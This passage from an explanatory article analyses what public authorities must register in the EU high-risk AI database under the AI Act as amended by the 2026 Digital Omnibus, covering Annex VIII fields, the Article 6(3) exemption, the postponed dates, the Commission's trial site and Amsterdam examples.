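| Certain other systems go into the database | Annex III now includes emotion recognition and some biometric categorisation. There is no wider category for systems that affect access to goods and services. | Narrowed |
| No exemption for policing and migration | Authorities must register, but the public cannot see the entries. | Narrowed |
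| Entries give purpose, context, logic and people affected | The provider describes the purpose and logic. The deployer has no separate field for context or people affected. | Narrowed |
| Deployers assess the effect on rights and publish the results | Public bodies and some private deployers must do an assessment. Public authorities enter a summary, except in policing and migration. | Narrowed |
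| The database is free to use, navigable and machine-readable | The public part must be publicly available, easy to navigate and machine-readable. | Accepted |
| Providers cannot decide that a listed system is not high-risk | They can, under the Article 6(3) exemption. | Refused |

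## What must a public authority register under the Act, and from when?

A public authority must register its use of a high-risk AI system in the EU database before it starts using the system. On the most coherent reading of the dates, this duty begins on 2 December 2027, and for systems already on the market by then, authorities have until 2 August 2030. The duty covers only uses listed in Annex III, so a city can have a long public register of its own and few or no entries in the EU database. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed the dates but not the duty to register.

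### Registering a use

Article 49(3) requires a public authority to register itself, select the system in the database and register its use. Anyone acting on an authority's behalf must do the same, so a private contractor that runs benefits checks for a city must also register. The article appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act.

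An authority can select only a system that its provider has already entered in the database. Under Article 26(8), an authority that finds the system missing must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. A city therefore has good reason to ask a vendor for the link to the system's entry before signing a contract.

The authority's own entry is short. Section C of Annex VIII, the Act's list of registration data, has five items:

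- the authority's name, address and contact details;
- the same details for the person who submits the entry on its behalf;
- a link to the provider's entry;
- a summary of the findings of the fundamental rights impact assessment;
- a summary of the data protection impact assessment, where the authority had to do one.

The provider's entry covers only the product, so any information specific to the city has to come from the two summaries, mainly the one on fundamental rights. In the full assessment, Article 27 requires the authority to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. The authority must also explain how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain.

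That is close to what the campaigners wanted the public to see. But the authority sends the results, on a completed template, to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The public gets only the summary. Annex VIII sets no minimum length for it, so one city may explain its use of a system in a page and another in two sentences.

The Omnibus made the assessment easier to write. An authority may now refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them in. The Commission's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire for authorities to fill in, which could make the assessments easier to compare but may also encourage generic answers.

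Article 26(11) separately requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. The campaigners had asked for this notice to link to the database entry. The Act does not require the link, so recipients may have to find the entry themselves.

Private deployers may register voluntarily, according to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A private company that provides a public service must do the impact assessment and send the results to the supervisor, but it has to register only if it acts on behalf of a public authority.

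### Police, borders and infrastructure

Article 49(4) requires biometric, policing and migration systems used in law enforcement or border control to be registered in a non-public section, which only the Commission and certain national supervisors can open. The authority enters only the first three items on the list above and omits both summaries. The provider leaves out the description of the system's data and logic.

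Under Article 5(2), police may be authorised to use live facial recognition in public places only if they have done the impact assessment and registered the system. In an urgent case, they may start using the system before registering it, provided they register it without undue delay.

AI systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, are not registered in the EU database. Article 49(5) requires registration "at national level" but does not specify who registers, what they enter or whether the public can read it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database refers users to their national authorities. Deployers of these systems also do not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment.

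### Systems that providers exempt

A use can be listed in Annex III without the system being high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights because it only:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- detects departures from earlier decision-making patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
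- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about an individual. A program that scores how likely a claimant is to commit fraud would therefore not qualify, but one that checks whether a claimant has attached every required document might.

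The exemption matters for authorities because they have to register only high-risk systems. If the vendor of a document checker relies on the exemption, the cities that buy the product don't have to register it or do an impact assessment. The database would then contain only the vendor's entry, much as it would have under the 2021 proposal.

The Commission's Omnibus proposal, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) dates to 19 November 2025, would have removed that entry too. Parliament and the Council rejected this and kept a simplified duty to register, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. In the preamble to their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they call registration of exempted systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". To reduce the cost, they deleted two of the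 nine items on the provider's form, points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII Section B.

Point 7 required a short summary of why the provider considered its system not to be high-risk. Point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was available. The provider must still name the condition it relies on, so a reader will learn that the provider thinks its system performs a "narrow procedural task", but not why. The provider has to write down its full reasoning before selling the system or putting it into service. Supervisors can ask for that reasoning, but Article 6 gives journalists and claimants no right to it.

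Deleting point 7 probably saves little work, because a provider that has already written its assessment could summarise it in a paragraph. The argument for the deletion is that these systems should pose little risk and that supervisors can get the reasoning anyway. Deleting point 9 leaves even less information about where the systems are used. Cities do not register exempted systems, and vendors no longer have to name the countries where they offer them, so a Dutch reader cannot tell from the required fields whether a product is available in the Netherlands.

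The Omnibus did not amend Article 49(4), which still requires providers of exempted policing and migration systems to enter the information listed in the deleted point 9.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The legislators' main stated reasons were that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late.

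Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design has not changed.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the registration deadline depends on when the first copy of a model lawfully reached the market. If a vendor sells a benefits-screening system to one city in November 2027 and a second city buys the same version in 2029, both would apparently have until August 2030 to register, even though the second city began using the system well after the rules took effect. Vendors thus have a reason to sell a first copy before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged.

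AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases, such as the Schengen Information System, must comply with the Act by 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027.

### Has the duty to register already started?

The Omnibus may have left the registration duty on its old date by accident. The Act's rules on high-risk systems are in Chapter III. The legislators postponed Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter, which define high-risk systems, set the technical requirements and list the duties of providers and deployers. They did not mention Section 5, which contains the registration duty in Article 49. According to the client briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, authorities have had to register since that day.

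This reading is hard to defend because Article 49(3) applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes an Annex III system high-risk, is in Section 1 and does not apply until December 2027. Annex III is headed "High-risk AI systems", but the heading goes on to refer back to Article 6(2), so the annex does not seem to identify high-risk systems by itself.

The forms would also make little sense, because a provider would have to upload a declaration that its system meets requirements not yet in force, and an authority would have to summarise an assessment it does not yet have to do. Article 26(8)'s ban on using unregistered systems also starts only in December 2027.

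Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion. It gives a grace period to systems that were on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III". If that means December 2027, the grace period covers a system that a city starts using today. But the phrase is unclear, because different parts of Chapter III now apply from different dates.

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement and legacy system grace period*, an entry in an unofficial tracker of digital laws, dates a registration requirement for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The official texts are less clear. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union discuss only Sections 1 to 3 in the preamble to the Omnibus, and the European Commission writes on the home page of its *High-Risk AI Systems Database* that public administrations "are obliged to register", but gives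 no date. December 2027 is the better reading, but a city that wants to start using a benefits system before then would be wise to ask its national supervisor.

### The Commission's trial site

That home page is headed "POC", for proof of concept, although the European Commission also describes the site there as the official database. A copy of the Commission's *Deployments* page from 26 August 2026 lists 22 uses and shows 15 of them, which appear to be test data. The deployers include "Demo Deployer", "TestPTS" and "six-seven". A product called "VisionAI 3000", filed under education, has six users, including "The Hague Police Department" and "Stockholm Border Control Agency". Eleven of the 15 entries are dated 18 June 2026.

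These entries are not reliable evidence that The Hague's police or the city of Vienna, which is also on the list, uses such a system. But the page does preview the layout. Each row gives the system, its deployer, the area of use and the system's status. If the Commission keeps this design, residents will be able to see which authority uses which product, something the 2021 database could not show.

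### Three systems, two registers

Amsterdam's parking control system is the easiest case. The Commission's 2021 list did not cover it, and neither does the final Annex III, because number plates are not biometric data and checking payments has no safety function. The system therefore belongs in a city register but not in the EU database.

It is less certain whether Annex III covers the holiday-rental model. The model estimated the risk that residents were breaking the city's housing rules, and Annex III has a similar item on assessing the risk that a person will commit an offence. That item applies only to systems used by or for law enforcement authorities, which the Act defines by their powers over criminal offences. A city department enforcing housing rules probably falls outside that definition, and the model scored reports about homes rather than people. A lawyer would still want to check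 which powers the inspectors had and whether any of the breaches were crimes.

If the model did count as law enforcement, its entry would go into the non-public section of the EU database, where residents could not read it. The question is now theoretical, since Amsterdam has stopped using the model.

Suppose the city buys a system that evaluates whether people are eligible for social assistance. Annex III lists this use, and evaluating individual claimants from their personal data is normally profiling, so the vendor could not claim the exemption. The vendor must register the product, and the city must register its use. If the city builds the system itself, it must make both entries.

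The table also includes the document checker from the earlier example. Its entries are based on the assumptions that the city keeps publishing its algorithms voluntarily and that the duty to register has begun for the two benefits systems.

| System | High-risk under Annex III? | City register | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking control | No | Yes | No |
| Holiday-rental risk model | Probably not; depends on whether the inspectors count as law enforcement | Yes, marked "out of use" | No. If high-risk and back in use, a non-public entry |
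| Benefits-eligibility system (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with entries for both the product and the city's use |
| Benefits document checker (hypothetical) | Uncertain; exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task and no profiling | Yes | If exempt, the provider's entry only |

### The Dutch national register

The AI Act does not require Dutch bodies to use the national Algorithm Register, and an entry there does not satisfy Article 49(3). Cities have so far published in it voluntarily. The ministries' promise to register their high-risk systems was a political commitment, separate from the Act.

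A Dutch city with a benefits-eligibility system may therefore end up describing it on two different forms. The national form has fields for the legal basis and the risks. The authority's part of the EU form has neither, though the city may cover them in its summaries. Only the EU entry is compulsory, but a claimant who wants to challenge a decision may learn more from the national one, if the city has filled it in.
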